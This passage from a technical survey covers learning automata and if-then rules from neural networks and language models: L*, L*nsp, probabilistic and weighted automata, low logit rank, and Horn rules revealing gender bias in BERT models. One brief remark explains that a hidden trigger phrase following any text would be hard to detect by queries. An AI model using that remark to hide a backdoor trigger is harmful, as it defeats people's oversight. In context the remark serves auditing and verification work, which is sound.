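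The copy has to give the same verdict as the transformer on each training string, and its final hidden state should be close to the vector from which the transformer computes that verdict. In the BERT-family models used, this is the vector at a special marker in front of the string. The copy also reuses the transformer's output layer. In tests on four languages, matching the vectors as well as the verdicts raised the fidelity of the extracted DFA from 51% to 76% for the Tomita 6 grammar, and by between 4.7 and 5.7 percentage points for the other three.

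The DFA agreed with the transformer on every test string for eight of the 16 regular languages. For three more languages, which the transformer had learned fairly well, they agreed on between 95% and 99% of strings. Agreement was much lower for most languages that the transformer had failed to learn. For binary numbers divisible by 3, the DFA agreed with the transformer on only 69% of strings and had about 30 states, while the smallest correct DFA has three.

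Zhang and colleagues take the large automata as evidence that transformers memorize long patterns instead of learning the rule. This evidence is less direct than it would be for a recurrent network, because L* queries the copy and not the transformer itself. Each state reflects a real difference in the copy's behavior, but the transformer may not share that difference. The copy for divisibility by 3 agreed with the transformer on only 65% of strings, so some of the 30 states may describe copying errors. Checking every counterexample against the original transformer would help distinguish these errors from the transformer's own behavior.

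Their result for Parity is hard to interpret. The transformer was right on 50.1% of strings, and the copy agreed with the transformer on 49.9%, but the DFA extracted from the copy agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. If these figures all come from the same strings, the DFA must disagree with the copy on almost half of them. Possibly the transformer gave nearly every string the same label, which an automaton with a single state could match. The DFA would then describe the transformer well, but its accuracy would not be due to the copy.

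Adriaensen and Maene consider the copy redundant. They argue that a transformer that recognizes a regular language must compute which state each history leads to, and that its activations before the output layer represent the result. A DFA extracted from a copy also reflects the copy's hidden states, which need not correspond to anything in the transformer.

The argument is convincing for networks that have to predict the state, the task Adriaensen and Maene used to test whether their extraction is faithful. If the output must differ between two states, so must the vector from which the network computes it. A network that only accepts or rejects doesn't need a different vector for every state. A transformer could compute the approval agent's rule and produce the same final vector for $\varepsilon$ and $a$, since it accepts both and can attend to the approval when a payment arrives. A teacher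 that treats this vector as the state would then put $\varepsilon$ and $a$ in the same region and never extend $a$ to $ap$. A recurrent copy must store the difference in its hidden state, because it cannot attend to earlier inputs.

It is still unclear whether the copy helps in practice, because the two papers use different languages, networks and test strings, so their fidelity figures are not comparable. When the transformer is run directly, every answer comes from the system being described. The copy adds a source of error, and it has to imitate the network well on the unusual strings that are missing from its training data.

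### Do larger transformers have usable states?

Later work suggests that clear states appear mainly when a transformer has learned a language well. In one experiment, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three regular languages, then trained a linear classifier to identify the DFA's state from the transformer's activations. The states were linearly separable for two languages that the transformer had learned perfectly. For the third, on which its accuracy never exceeded 98.3%, the activations for different states were mixed together. If this pattern is general, activations are least helpful for the imperfect networks whose errors an extracted specification should reveal.

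Finding states in the activations does not prove that training put them there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, and sorted their activations into four clusters with k-means. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* then compared the probabilities of jumps between clusters with those of jumps between the real states. The table gives the average error, measured as a KL divergence (0 is a perfect match), for versions of the process that differ in how clearly the visible symbols reveal the hidden state.

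| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest version, an untrained transformer did almost as well as a trained one, so the clusters mostly reflected the input and the architecture. In the hardest version, the clusters were hardly better than shuffled labels, even though every trained model predicted the next symbol almost optimally. So a model can make nearly optimal predictions without its activations forming a few useful clusters. This problem affects L* less than pure clustering, because L* adds a state only when the network's outputs differ. But its teacher still needs good regions to find those differences.

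All these experiments use artificial languages or processes with only a few states. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) compares automata and transformers only by function. A large language model may treat many inputs alike for a particular computation, as a DFA does with histories that lead to the same state. But the model's states are continuous and spread over many activations, with no exact boundaries for a teacher to find.

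Some recent methods do not use hidden states. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) adapts an extraction method that searches the internal states of recurrent networks. It replaces this search with random sampling and a PAC guarantee so that the method works for any architecture. For agents built on large language models, Cho and colleagues use visible traces instead of activations, and *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) learns automata using abstractions guided by a language model.

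## Learning from a language model's probabilities

Most of the learners described so far get one label per query, usually yes or no. A language model gives much more information, because after any history it assigns a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text it reads and writes). A learner can use these probabilities to find which strings the model can produce and how likely each is. It can also look for a simple mathematical relationship between the predictions that follow different histories.

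### The strings a model can produce

Most language models can produce any string, because the softmax function, which turns their scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. But programs that generate text usually discard unlikely tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches $p$, and min-p sampling keeps every token at least $p$ times as likely as the top one. The strings that remain possible form the model's truncated support. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) study how to learn a DFA for this set in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*.

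Let $C(y)$ be the set of tokens that the sampling rule keeps after the history $y$, which may include a marker for the end of the string. The truncated support is

$$L = \{w_1 \dots w_N :\ w_{n+1} \in C(w_1 \dots w_n) \text{ for } 0 \le n < N, \text{ and } \text{end} \in C(w_1 \dots w_N)\}.$$

To answer a membership query, the teacher runs the model on the word and checks every step. The same run produces what Bhattamishra and colleagues call next-symbol labels. For each prefix of the word, one bit records whether the string could end there, and one bit for each symbol in the alphabet records whether that symbol could come next and still lead to a complete string. With $k$ symbols in the alphabet, a word of length $N$ has $(k+1)(N+1)$ of these bits. They are correct as long as the model eventually finishes every string it starts.

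Suppose a language model writes logs that follow the rule of the approval agent. The log $aa$ comes with nine bits, which show that the log may end at any point, that an approval may always come next, and that a payment may follow either approval but may not come first. The learner in the original example used four queries to check that a run in breach stays in breach, whereas here a single bit establishes this for every continuation of $p$.

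These labels let a learner identify a DFA from positive examples alone, meaning strings that belong to the language. Without the labels this can be impossible. For example, if the target contains only strings of ones, no positive example rules out the hypothesis that every binary string is allowed. With the labels, any wrong hypothesis disagrees with some positive example, provided the language is not empty. The hypothesis and the target must differ on some word $z$. If the target accepts $z$, then $z$ is the example. If the target rejects $z$ but accepts some extension of it, that extension is the example, because the hypothesis gives the wrong bit at the prefix $z$. Otherwise, some prefixes of $z$ can still be completed to a string in the target, but $z$ itself cannot. Any completion of the longest such prefix is a positive example, and the hypothesis wrongly allows the next symbol of $z$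 after that prefix.

### Hard cases that remain

The labels make some hard problems easy. If a network accepts only one word, and that word has ten letters, finding it could take more than $10^{14}$ ordinary membership queries but takes only ten with next-symbol labels. The first query can be any word, since the bits for the empty prefix reveal the first letter. The next query begins with that letter and reveals the second letter, and so on.

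But this works only if the labels differ between histories. Suppose the model accepts every binary string that ends in a secret sequence of 40 bits. Any prefix can be extended to an accepted string, so every continuation bit is 1. A query of 1,000 bits rules out at most 961 of the $2^{40}$ possible endings, so the learner may need more than a billion such queries. A trigger phrase that can appear after any text would be similarly hard to find.

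Labels do not generally make random examples easier to learn from. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) prove this in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* by making almost all the labels useless. They take a DFA that accepts only some strings $u$ of $N$ bits and construct a new DFA that reads one more bit $b$ and accepts $ub$ if the old one accepts $u$ or $b = 1$.

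Every string $u1$ is now a positive example. Before the last bit, both symbols are always possible and the string can never end. After $u$, the symbol 1 is always possible, while 0 is possible only if the old DFA accepts $u$. The only information in the labels for $u1$ is therefore the ordinary yes-or-no label for $u$. An efficient learner for labeled positive examples could then learn efficiently from ordinary examples too, which the cryptographic results of Kearns and Valiant make unlikely. The same three researchers had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that polynomial-time learning was possible in this setting, and they now withdraw that claim.

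### L*nsp

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade get around these obstacles with a query that suits language models. In a generative query, the learner supplies a prefix and the model completes it. Their algorithm, L*nsp, first has the model generate a sample of strings with next-symbol labels. It then builds hypotheses from access words and test suffixes as L* does, and compares each hypothesis with the sample. At the first wrong bit, it constructs an ordinary counterexample:

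- If the hypothesis is wrong about whether the string can end at some prefix, that prefix is the counterexample.
- If the hypothesis allows a symbol that the model rules out, the learner follows the hypothesis from there to an accepting state. The hypothesis accepts the resulting word and the model does not.
- If the hypothesis rules out a symbol that the model allows, the learner has the model complete the string after that symbol. The model accepts the resulting word and the hypothesis does not.

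For the approval logs, suppose the current hypothesis forbids all payments and the sample contains only $aa$. The hypothesis accepts $aa$, so an ordinary learner would find no error, but the labels show that a payment can follow the first approval. L*nsp therefore has the model continue from $ap$, which might produce $apaap$. The learner then processes this word as an ordinary counterexample.

If the truncated support is regular and its smallest DFA has $n$ states, L*nsp never builds a larger automaton. There are only finitely many DFAs of that size, and this gives a PAC guarantee. If $H$ is the number of DFAs with at most $n$ states, a sample of

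$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

strings is enough. With 22 states, two symbols and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 15,600 strings. The learner can use the same sample for all its hypotheses, because the bound covers every DFA of that size at once. With probability at least 99%, the final automaton then gets every label right on at least 99% of the strings the model generates.

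This standard is demanding because one wrong bit anywhere in a string counts as a failure. The user also doesn't have to invent a distribution over strings the model would never write. But if the model seldom takes a branch, the sample may show that the branch exists without showing what follows it.

### Experiments with L*nsp

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 11 regular languages: six Tomita grammars, Parity, and four languages of nested brackets with a limit on depth. The smallest DFAs for these languages have 2 to 86 states. The 86-state DFA is for a language with four kinds of brackets, nested up to three deep. L*nsp found 37 of its states on average with 10 strings, 85.6 with 100, and all 86 in every run with 1,000. Almost 99% of the corrections came from the third kind of mismatch, in which the hypothesis ruled out a symbol that the model allowed.

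In a separate comparison, L* received the same kind of data with only yes-or-no labels and did not recover this automaton even from 1,000 strings. About 99.5% of the strings were positive, so there were few negative examples to correct a hypothesis that accepted too many strings.

The Parity network shows how the method can find errors that ordinary sampling misses. With 10 or 100 strings, every run returned the intended two-state automaton. With 1,000 strings, seven of the ten runs found disagreements, and one run produced an automaton with 26 states. All 1,000 strings in that run's sample correctly had an odd number of ones. But the researchers then compared the 26-state automaton with the correct one and obtained 1,000 strings on which the two differed, and the network was wrong on 987 of them. For example, it could generate a 14-symbol string containing two ones separated by nine zeros.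 Extraction took less than 10 seconds, and finding the strings took another 16 seconds.

They also tried larger language models from Meta, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, that work on bytes instead of word pieces. They described a language in the prompt, gave examples, and limited the output to two symbols and a line break that marked the end. L*nsp learned from 100 strings, using top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$. The table compares the extracted automaton with the smallest DFA for the language in the prompt, giving the share of 1,000 new strings on which each matched all of the model's labels.

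| Language in the prompt | 1B: states | 1B: extracted | 1B: intended | 7B: states | 7B: extracted | 7B: intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" repeated | 10 | 100% | 0% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| no "000" | 7 | 99.5% | 0% | 35 | 99.6% | 0% |
| zeros, ones, zeros, ones | 61 | 99.8% | 72.1% | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| odd number of ones | 31 | 99.2% | 0% | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% |
| brackets up to four deep | 53 | 94.0% | 22.9% | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% |

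In every case but one, the extracted automata describe the models far better than the intended automata do. However, the zeros make the models look worse than they are. For the first language, the automaton extracted from the smaller model differs from the intended one on only two strings. All strings share the empty prefix, so one unusual label there is enough to make every string count as wrong.

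Comparing the automata also showed how the two models differ. The smaller model was usually too permissive and accepted strings with unclosed brackets, such as "((())". The larger one made fewer mistakes, mostly rejecting valid strings such as "00000".

These automata describe a model together with its prompt and sampling rule. When the researchers raised $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95, the automaton for the smaller model and the first language had more than 500 erroneous strings, up from two. The method also failed on a slightly harder task with two kinds of brackets, where fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were correct. L*nsp found more than 1,000 states without matching its sample, and a partial automaton with 384 states reached 64%.

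Ordinary vocabularies would also make the table that L*nsp fills much larger, because its size grows with the number of states, tests and tokens multiplied together. With 1,000 states, 1,000 tests and 50,000 tokens, it would have 50 billion cells. When the tokens are word pieces, the extracted DFA describes sequences of tokens and generally cannot be read as a rule about characters. For example, a model whose vocabulary includes "1", "0", "10" and "00" can write "100" in three ways and may treat them differently.

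### When are two distributions the same?

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) distinguishes common outputs from rare ones, which a model's support does not. It consists of a set of states $Q$, a start state, a transition function $\tau: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, and a function $\pi$ that assigns each state a distribution over the next symbol and the end marker. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path.

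To learn such an automaton by queries, the learner can fill the observation table with probability distributions instead of yes/no answers. It is then difficult to decide when two rows are the same, because a network's probabilities after two different histories almost never agree in every digit. If the learner requires equality, nearly every history becomes a separate state. Pasti and colleagues published an exact version of L* for deterministic weighted automata in 2024, but such a method needs a target with finitely many exact states.

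Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) proposed a tolerance $t$, under which two distributions count as equal if no symbol's probability differs by more than $t$. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* that this relation is not transitive. With $t = 0.05$, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. A history with the middle value could belong to either of two states, so the automaton can depend on the order in which the learner processes the histories.

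Mayr and colleagues instead divide the possible distributions into fixed classes. They write $\rho =_S \rho'$ if two distributions belong to the same class, and call two histories equivalent if this holds after every continuation:

$$u \equiv_S v \iff \text{for every } w \in \Sigma^*:\ \pi(uw) =_S \pi(vw),$$

where $\pi(u)$ is the model's distribution after the history $u$. This is the Myhill-Nerode relation with classes of distributions in place of verdicts. It is a congruence, which means that equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same symbol follows both. If there are finitely many classes of histories, there is again a smallest automaton with one state per class, and the learner can find it.

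The user chooses which features of the probabilities the classes preserve. Quantization divides the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal intervals and treats probabilities in the same interval as equal. Other choices compare the ranking of the symbols by probability, or just the $r$ most likely symbols. Any fixed boundary is somewhat arbitrary. With $\kappa = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 count as different, while 0.01 and 0.499 count as the same.

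In one example, a PDFA over the symbols 0 and 1 has five states. Quantization with $\kappa = 2$ puts the distributions of the first three states in one class, because no symbol has a probability of one half or more in any of them. The three states still stay separate, because reading one or two 1's from them leads to distributions in different classes. If only the most likely symbol matters, the last three states merge, because the end marker is most likely in all of them and no symbol leads out of the group.

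The algorithm gives the merged state the distribution of one of the original states. In the example, the merged state ends the string with probability 7/16, but the correct probability for two of the three original states is 10/16. Someone could use this automaton to check which symbol the model ranks first, but not to check that a forbidden output has a probability below 1%.

### Results for probabilistic automata

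Mayr and colleagues first extracted PDFAs from a recurrent network trained on TATA boxes, short DNA sequences that help control genes. The automaton had 811 states with $\kappa = 10$, 299 when only the letters' ranking by probability mattered, and 79 when only the most likely letter mattered. A criterion based on the biology, whether A and T together are at least as likely as G and C, gave 54 states. All four automata passed a sampling test with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. The sequences are six letters long, and there are only 5,461 DNA sequences of up to that length, so 811 states is a modest compression.

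A second network predicted the next event in file system logs, which had an alphabet of 30 symbols. None of the extractions from this network finished within 10,000 seconds. The table shows how often the unfinished automata disagreed with the network on 1,000 test logs.

| What the classes preserve | States | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities in 3 intervals | 660 | 3% |
| probabilities in 5 intervals | 3,014 | 80% |
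| probabilities in 10 intervals | 7,289 | 62% |
| the 3 most likely symbols | 1,616 | 23% |
| the 6 most likely symbols | 2,087 | 66% |
| the 6 most likely symbols in order | 8,837 | 100% |

Finer classes gave worse automata because the learner ran out of time. In the runs with ten intervals and with six ordered symbols, it made only one equivalence query. The only accurate automaton records only whether each event's probability is below one third, between one and two thirds, or higher. The network is meant to flag a log as abnormal when an event is not among the most likely ones, and these three intervals usually do not determine which events those are.

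Comparing two models can be much easier than describing either. Mayr and colleagues used their learner to compare two transformers trained on malicious web requests, one with 27,000 parameters and the other with 6.5 million. Both predicted the next character with more than 97% accuracy. Within 60 seconds, the learner found that the models ranked different characters as most likely at the start of a request. Automata extracted from each model separately still had high error rates after 12,000 seconds.

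In 2024, members of the same group extended the approach to GPT-2, an early large language model, with rules that restricted its output. These rules set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. The new congruence accounts for this, so the learner does not have to distinguish histories by what follows a forbidden token. Because the rules apply to tokens, a rule that permits numbers must specify whether "12" may be a single token or must be two, and this choice can change the probabilities the analyst wants to measure.

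### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton avoids the question of whether two histories are the same. It keeps a vector of $d$ numbers instead of a single current state, and each symbol multiplies the vector by a matrix. The weight of a word is

$$f(w_1 \dots w_N) = \alpha^\top A_{w_1} \cdots A_{w_N}\, \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the starting vector and $\beta$ converts the final vector into a number. A PDFA is the special case in which only one entry of the vector is ever nonzero.

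Suppose the infinite table behind L* holds the number $f(uv)$ instead of yes or no for each history $u$ and continuation $v$. The size of the smallest weighted automaton for $f$ then depends on the table's rank rather than its number of different rows. The rank is the number of rows needed to express all the others as weighted sums, and by a classical theorem the automaton has that many states.

Spectral methods use this theorem directly. They fill in part of the table, split it into components with a singular value decomposition, drop the weak components, and compute the matrices from the rest. Small numerical differences have little effect on the result because they mostly end up in the weak components. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian applied such a method to recurrent networks in 2018.

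Okudono and colleagues instead kept the counterexample loop of L*. They used regression to map a recurrent network's hidden vectors to the vectors of the weighted automaton, and used this mapping to guide the search for words on which the network and the automaton disagree. The mapping plays the same role as the regions that Weiss and colleagues drew in the activation space.

Both methods can produce accurate models that are hard to interpret, because the matrices may have negative entries and a coordinate of the vector may not correspond to any recognizable situation. Weighted automata are also harder to use as specifications than DFAs, because in general no algorithm can decide whether a weighted automaton gives some word a weight above a given threshold.

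### From probabilities to logits

A large language model's table of probabilities does not have low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) explain why in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. If we pick a few histories at random, the texts likely to follow one are almost impossible after the others. The rows for these histories barely overlap, so none is close to a weighted sum of the rest.

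The same researchers had found a more suitable table six weeks earlier. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, use logits, which are logarithms of probabilities, shifted so that they average zero over all tokens. The rows of their matrix are histories $h$. Each column is a future $f$ together with a token $z$, and the entry is

$$\mathcal{L}(h, (f, z)) = \log \Pr[z \mid hf] - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z' \in \Sigma} \log \Pr[z' \mid hf].$$

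If this matrix has rank $d$, then $d$ numbers summarize everything about a history that affects later predictions. Golowich and colleagues proved that such a model is equivalent to a simple recurrent network called an input-switched affine network (ISAN). At each step, the network multiplies its state vector by a matrix that depends on the current token and may also depend on the position in the text. A softmax then turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

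A low-rank model can be far smaller than a DFA. With 20 separate accounts, a DFA for the approval rule needs more than a million states. For a language model that writes logs of these accounts and makes unapproved payments very unlikely, an ISAN needs only 21 numbers, one for each account and one constant. An approval sets the account's number to 1, and a payment sets it back to 0.

### The rank of real models

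To measure the rank, Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. None had a definite rank. The singular values, which measure the strength of each component, decreased gradually, with the $i$-th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, $\alpha$ was about 0.536.

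If $\alpha$ is above $1/2$, each desired relative error needs only a fixed rank, however large the matrix becomes, but if $\alpha$ is below $1/2$, the rank must grow in proportion to the matrix's size once the desired error is small enough. An untrained OLMo model had $\alpha \approx 0.374$, so training seems to create the low-rank structure. The exponent hardly changed on smaller parts of the matrix, which suggests that it would hold for larger matrices.

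But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. The relative error falls as $r^{1/2-\alpha}$, or $r^{-0.036}$, where $r$ is the rank. If this law held for an arbitrarily large matrix, halving the error would take a rank more than 200 million times as high. "Low rank" here means that the rank needed for a good approximation need not grow with the number of histories, though it can still be enormous.

The structure is still strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed the row of a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows of other prompts, then generated continuations of the target by combining the model's logits on those other prompts. This worked to some extent even when the other prompts were random sequences of tokens. Over 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to the real model's than an earlier training checkpoint's were. But to find the weights, the researchers first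 had to query the model on the target prompt itself.

### A learning theorem and its output

Random samples are not enough to learn models of low logit rank efficiently, because even rank 2 can express parity with noise, which researchers widely believe is intractable to learn from samples. In 2024, Liu and Moitra proved that models whose table of probabilities has low rank can be learned efficiently with queries, where the learner chooses any history and samples what comes next. Golowich and colleagues first proved a similar theorem for models with exactly low logit rank, and in December 2025 extended it to models with approximately low logit rank.

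The December theorem assumes that the learner can submit any sequence and receive the logits of all possible next tokens. It also assumes that the model's logits are close to a matrix of rank $d$, on average over histories and futures drawn independently from the model. The learner then runs in time polynomial in the text length, the vocabulary size and $d$. It outputs a model whose total variation distance from the original is small, so the two models assign nearly the same probability to any set of strings.

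The algorithm resembles L*. For each position in the text, it keeps a set of basis histories, which correspond to access words, and a set of futures, which correspond to test suffixes. It expresses new histories as weighted sums of the basis histories and tests the result on text sampled from the model. If a prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds the future that exposed the error as a new column. Each counterexample reveals a new direction in a $d$-dimensional space, rather than a new state as in L*, so this can happen only about $d$ times per position, up to logarithmic factors.

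Errors in the weights of a weighted sum can multiply from one token to the next, a problem that DFAs do not have. The algorithm therefore solves a linear program at every step to recompute the weights for all positions and keep them within fixed limits.

Existing measurements do not satisfy the theorem's assumption that the average error at rank $d$ is at most $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Golowich and colleagues found that the error does decline as a power of $d$, but much more slowly, at about $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in rank only halves the error. They acknowledge the gap in the exponent but regard the theorem as the first such guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models.

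Even where the theorem applies, the output consists of stored logits for the basis histories, lists of futures, and a linear program to solve for each new token, rather than a short rule. This copy can generate text without access to the original network, but it has no finite set of states to search for a forbidden output. A small total variation distance doesn't rule out such an output either, because at a distance of 0.01 the copy could give zero probability to a set of strings that the original produces 1% of the time.

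Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced mostly readable text, including the sentence "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". An ISAN of that rank has a matrix of 16 million numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so each matrix is twice the size of the original network.

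## Learning if-then rules instead of automata

Automata suit policies for which the order of the inputs matters, but many decisions depend only on a fixed list of features. For example, an email filter might block a message because the recipient is outside the company and the attachment is confidential. If there are $n$ yes-or-no features, such a policy is a Boolean function, which gives a verdict for each of the $2^n$ combinations. If-then rules can describe this function, and people usually find them easier to read than an automaton.

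If the function can be anything, the learner has to query all $2^n$ combinations, because any of them could be an exception. Exact learning is efficient only if the rules have a restricted form.

### Stripping an input down to one condition

A term is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "external and confidential and not encrypted". A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is true if at least one of its terms is true. A DNF formula is monotone if no term contains "not", so adding a feature never changes the formula from true to false.

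Suppose the filter blocks an email if it is external and confidential, or if it contains a link and is a mass mailing. A fifth feature, urgent, has no effect. The learner first proposes that the filter blocks nothing. The teacher returns a blocked email that contains a link and is external, confidential and urgent. The learner then removes one feature at a time and puts it back if the filter no longer blocks the email.

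| Feature removed | Features left | Blocked? | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| external | confidential, link, urgent | no | puts it back |
| confidential | external, link, urgent | no | puts it back |
| link | external, confidential, urgent | yes | leaves it out |
| urgent | external, confidential | yes | leaves it out |

The two remaining features form a term of the target. Both are necessary because the filter allowed the email when either one was removed, even with other features present, and removing those other features cannot cause a block in a monotone function.

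The learner now proposes "external and confidential". If the next counterexample is external, contains a link and is a mass mailing, three more membership queries reduce it to the second term. The whole run takes 7 membership queries and 3 equivalence queries. In general, learning a monotone DNF with $t$ terms over $n$ features takes at most $tn$ membership queries and $t+1$ equivalence queries. For 20 terms and 100 features, that is at most 2,000 membership queries and 21 equivalence queries.

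This method fails if a feature can also prevent a block. If the filter allows encrypted emails, "external and confidential" is no longer a correct term. Adding "unencrypted" as a separate feature does not help, because the learner would try to remove it without adding "encrypted", and every email must be one or the other.

### Horn rules

A Horn rule has the form "if all the features in $P$ are present, then $q$ is present" or "if all the features in $P$ are present, the combination is not allowed". For example, the filter follows the Horn rule "if an allowed email is external and confidential, then it is encrypted". Each Horn rule corresponds to a term for blocked emails with at most one "not". For the encryption rule, that term is "external and confidential and not encrypted". A monotone DNF is the special case in which every rule ends in "not allowed".

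Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published an algorithm for learning sets of Horn rules in 1992. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, describe how it works. The learner starts with no rules and keeps a list of blocked examples:

- If the counterexample is an allowed email that the hypothesis blocks, the learner deletes every rule that the email violates.
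- If it is a blocked email that the hypothesis allows, the learner compares it with each stored example in turn and asks about the features they share. If these are fewer than the stored example has and the filter still blocks them, they replace the stored example. If this works for no stored example, the learner stores the new email.
- After each blocked counterexample, the learner rebuilds its rules. Each stored example becomes the "if" part of several rules, one for each feature it lacks and one that ends in "not allowed".

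Suppose the first counterexample is a blocked email that is external, confidential and urgent. The learner adds four rules for emails with these features: they must be encrypted, they must contain a link, they must be mass mailings, and they are not allowed. An allowed email with the same three features plus encryption refutes every rule except the one requiring encryption. The next counterexample is a blocked email that is external, confidential and contains a link. It shares only "external" and "confidential" with the stored example, and a membership query shows that the filter also blocks an email with just these two features. The learner rebuilds its rules from these two features, and an allowed email that is external, confidential and encrypted eliminates all the wrong ones. The run takes five equivalence queries and one membership query.

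Blum and colleagues prove that learning $m$ rules over $n$ features takes at most $(2n+1)m$ counterexamples and $(n+1)m^2$ membership queries, counting rules with the same "if" part as one. These bounds hold because the learner never stores more than $m$ examples, each example can shrink at most $n$ times, and every allowed counterexample removes at least one wrong conclusion. With 20 rules and 100 features, the limits are 4,020 counterexamples and 40,400 membership queries.

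Horn rules are also convenient as a specification because a program can compute what follows from a set of features in polynomial time, by applying the rules until they add nothing new.

### When the behavior is not Horn

If two combinations satisfy a set of Horn rules, so do the features they share. If the shared features include all of $P$, both combinations include $P$ and therefore $q$, so $q$ is shared too. The combinations a network allows need not have this property. Suppose a filter requires every email to be signed or encrypted. It allows urgent emails that are signed and urgent emails that are encrypted, but blocks an email that is only urgent. No correct Horn rule excludes that email. The 1992 algorithm can add rules to exclude it, delete them all when allowed emails contradict them, receive the same blocked email as a counterexample again, and repeat this cycle forever.

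Blum and colleagues therefore learn the shortest form of the Horn envelope, which is the set of all Horn rules that are true of the network. If the learner has found allowed examples whose shared features are exactly those of a blocked example, no rule in the envelope can exclude the blocked example. The learner then excludes that combination of features separately and continues, so the algorithm always terminates.

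The envelope contains no false rules, but it can leave out most of what a network does. For the filter that requires a signature or encryption, the envelope is empty, so with 20 features it excludes none of the 262,144 combinations that the filter blocks. In the worst case, the learner must also deal with each of these combinations individually, so the method is efficient only if there are few such exceptions. Blum and colleagues proved that learning envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning any formula that is an AND of ORs. Learning such formulas is the general DNF problem with "allowed" and "blocked" swapped.

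### General DNF formulas

For DNF formulas with $k$ terms and any number of "nots", Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich found an algorithm in 1992 whose running time is polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, made the first improvement since then, reducing the time to

$$\mathrm{poly}(n) \cdot 2^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{k})},$$

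where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The number of terms a learner can handle in polynomial time therefore rises from about $\log n$ to about $(\log n)^2$, up to smaller factors.

The algorithm uses membership queries to find a "stem" for each term, which is a part of the term that lacks at most $2k$ of its conditions. It also produces many false stems, which it cannot distinguish from the real ones. It combines each stem with small sets of other features and adjusts the weights of all these combinations after each counterexample until their weighted vote matches the target. The output is this weighted vote over many combinations, so it can be exactly right without revealing the $k$ rules.

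Formulas that nest AND and OR freely are harder still. Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues (2026) survey results by Víctor Dalmau, who showed that under cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time learner with membership queries can even predict such formulas approximately. This holds even for formulas without NOT. It is consistent with the result for monotone DNF because a short nested formula can have a very long DNF. For example, a rule that requires at least one feature from each of 20 pairs has more than a million terms in DNF. Membership queries alone are enough only for very simple formulas. If a formula uses only AND, only OR or only exclusive OR, $n+1$ queries identify it.

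### Occupation and gender in language models

Blum and colleagues applied the Horn approach to two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers used 26 features: five periods of birth, nine continents or regions, ten occupations and two genders. A combination could include at most one feature from each group. A program turned the features from the first three groups into a sentence with a blank at the start, such as "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". The model filled the blank with a pronoun, and the answer to the membership query was yes if the pronoun matched the gender in the combination. The researchers answered equivalence queries by testing random combinations. They limited each run to 50, 100 or 200 equivalence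 queries and ran each setting ten times per model.

The table shows rules that appeared in all ten runs with 200 equivalence queries.

| Rule | What it means for the model's pronouns | Models |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and male: not allowed | never "He" for a nurse | all four |
| priest, mathematician, footballer or banker, and female: not allowed | never "She" for these four occupations | all four |
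| dancer and male: not allowed | never "He" for a dancer | both large models |
| if lawyer and female, then Australia | "She" for a lawyer only with Australia | BERT-large |
| if diplomat and female, then Oceania | "She" for a diplomat only with Oceania | RoBERTa-large |

The stereotypes match what the researchers found by averaging the models' pronoun probabilities for each occupation. Such an average would hide the exception that the rules about Australia and Oceania describe, because it depends on a second feature.

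With an "unknown" option in each group, the encoding allows only $6 \times 10 \times 11 = 660$ different sentences, so running a model on all of them would have answered every equivalence query exactly. Instead, the equivalence queries were sampled, and runs with 200 of them took 12 to 16 hours on average. The rules were also still changing between 100 and 200 queries. With 100, almost all the rules that appeared in at least seven runs linked only occupation and gender. With 200, several more rules included a period or a continent, such as a rule against male dancers in Europe for the smaller BERT model.

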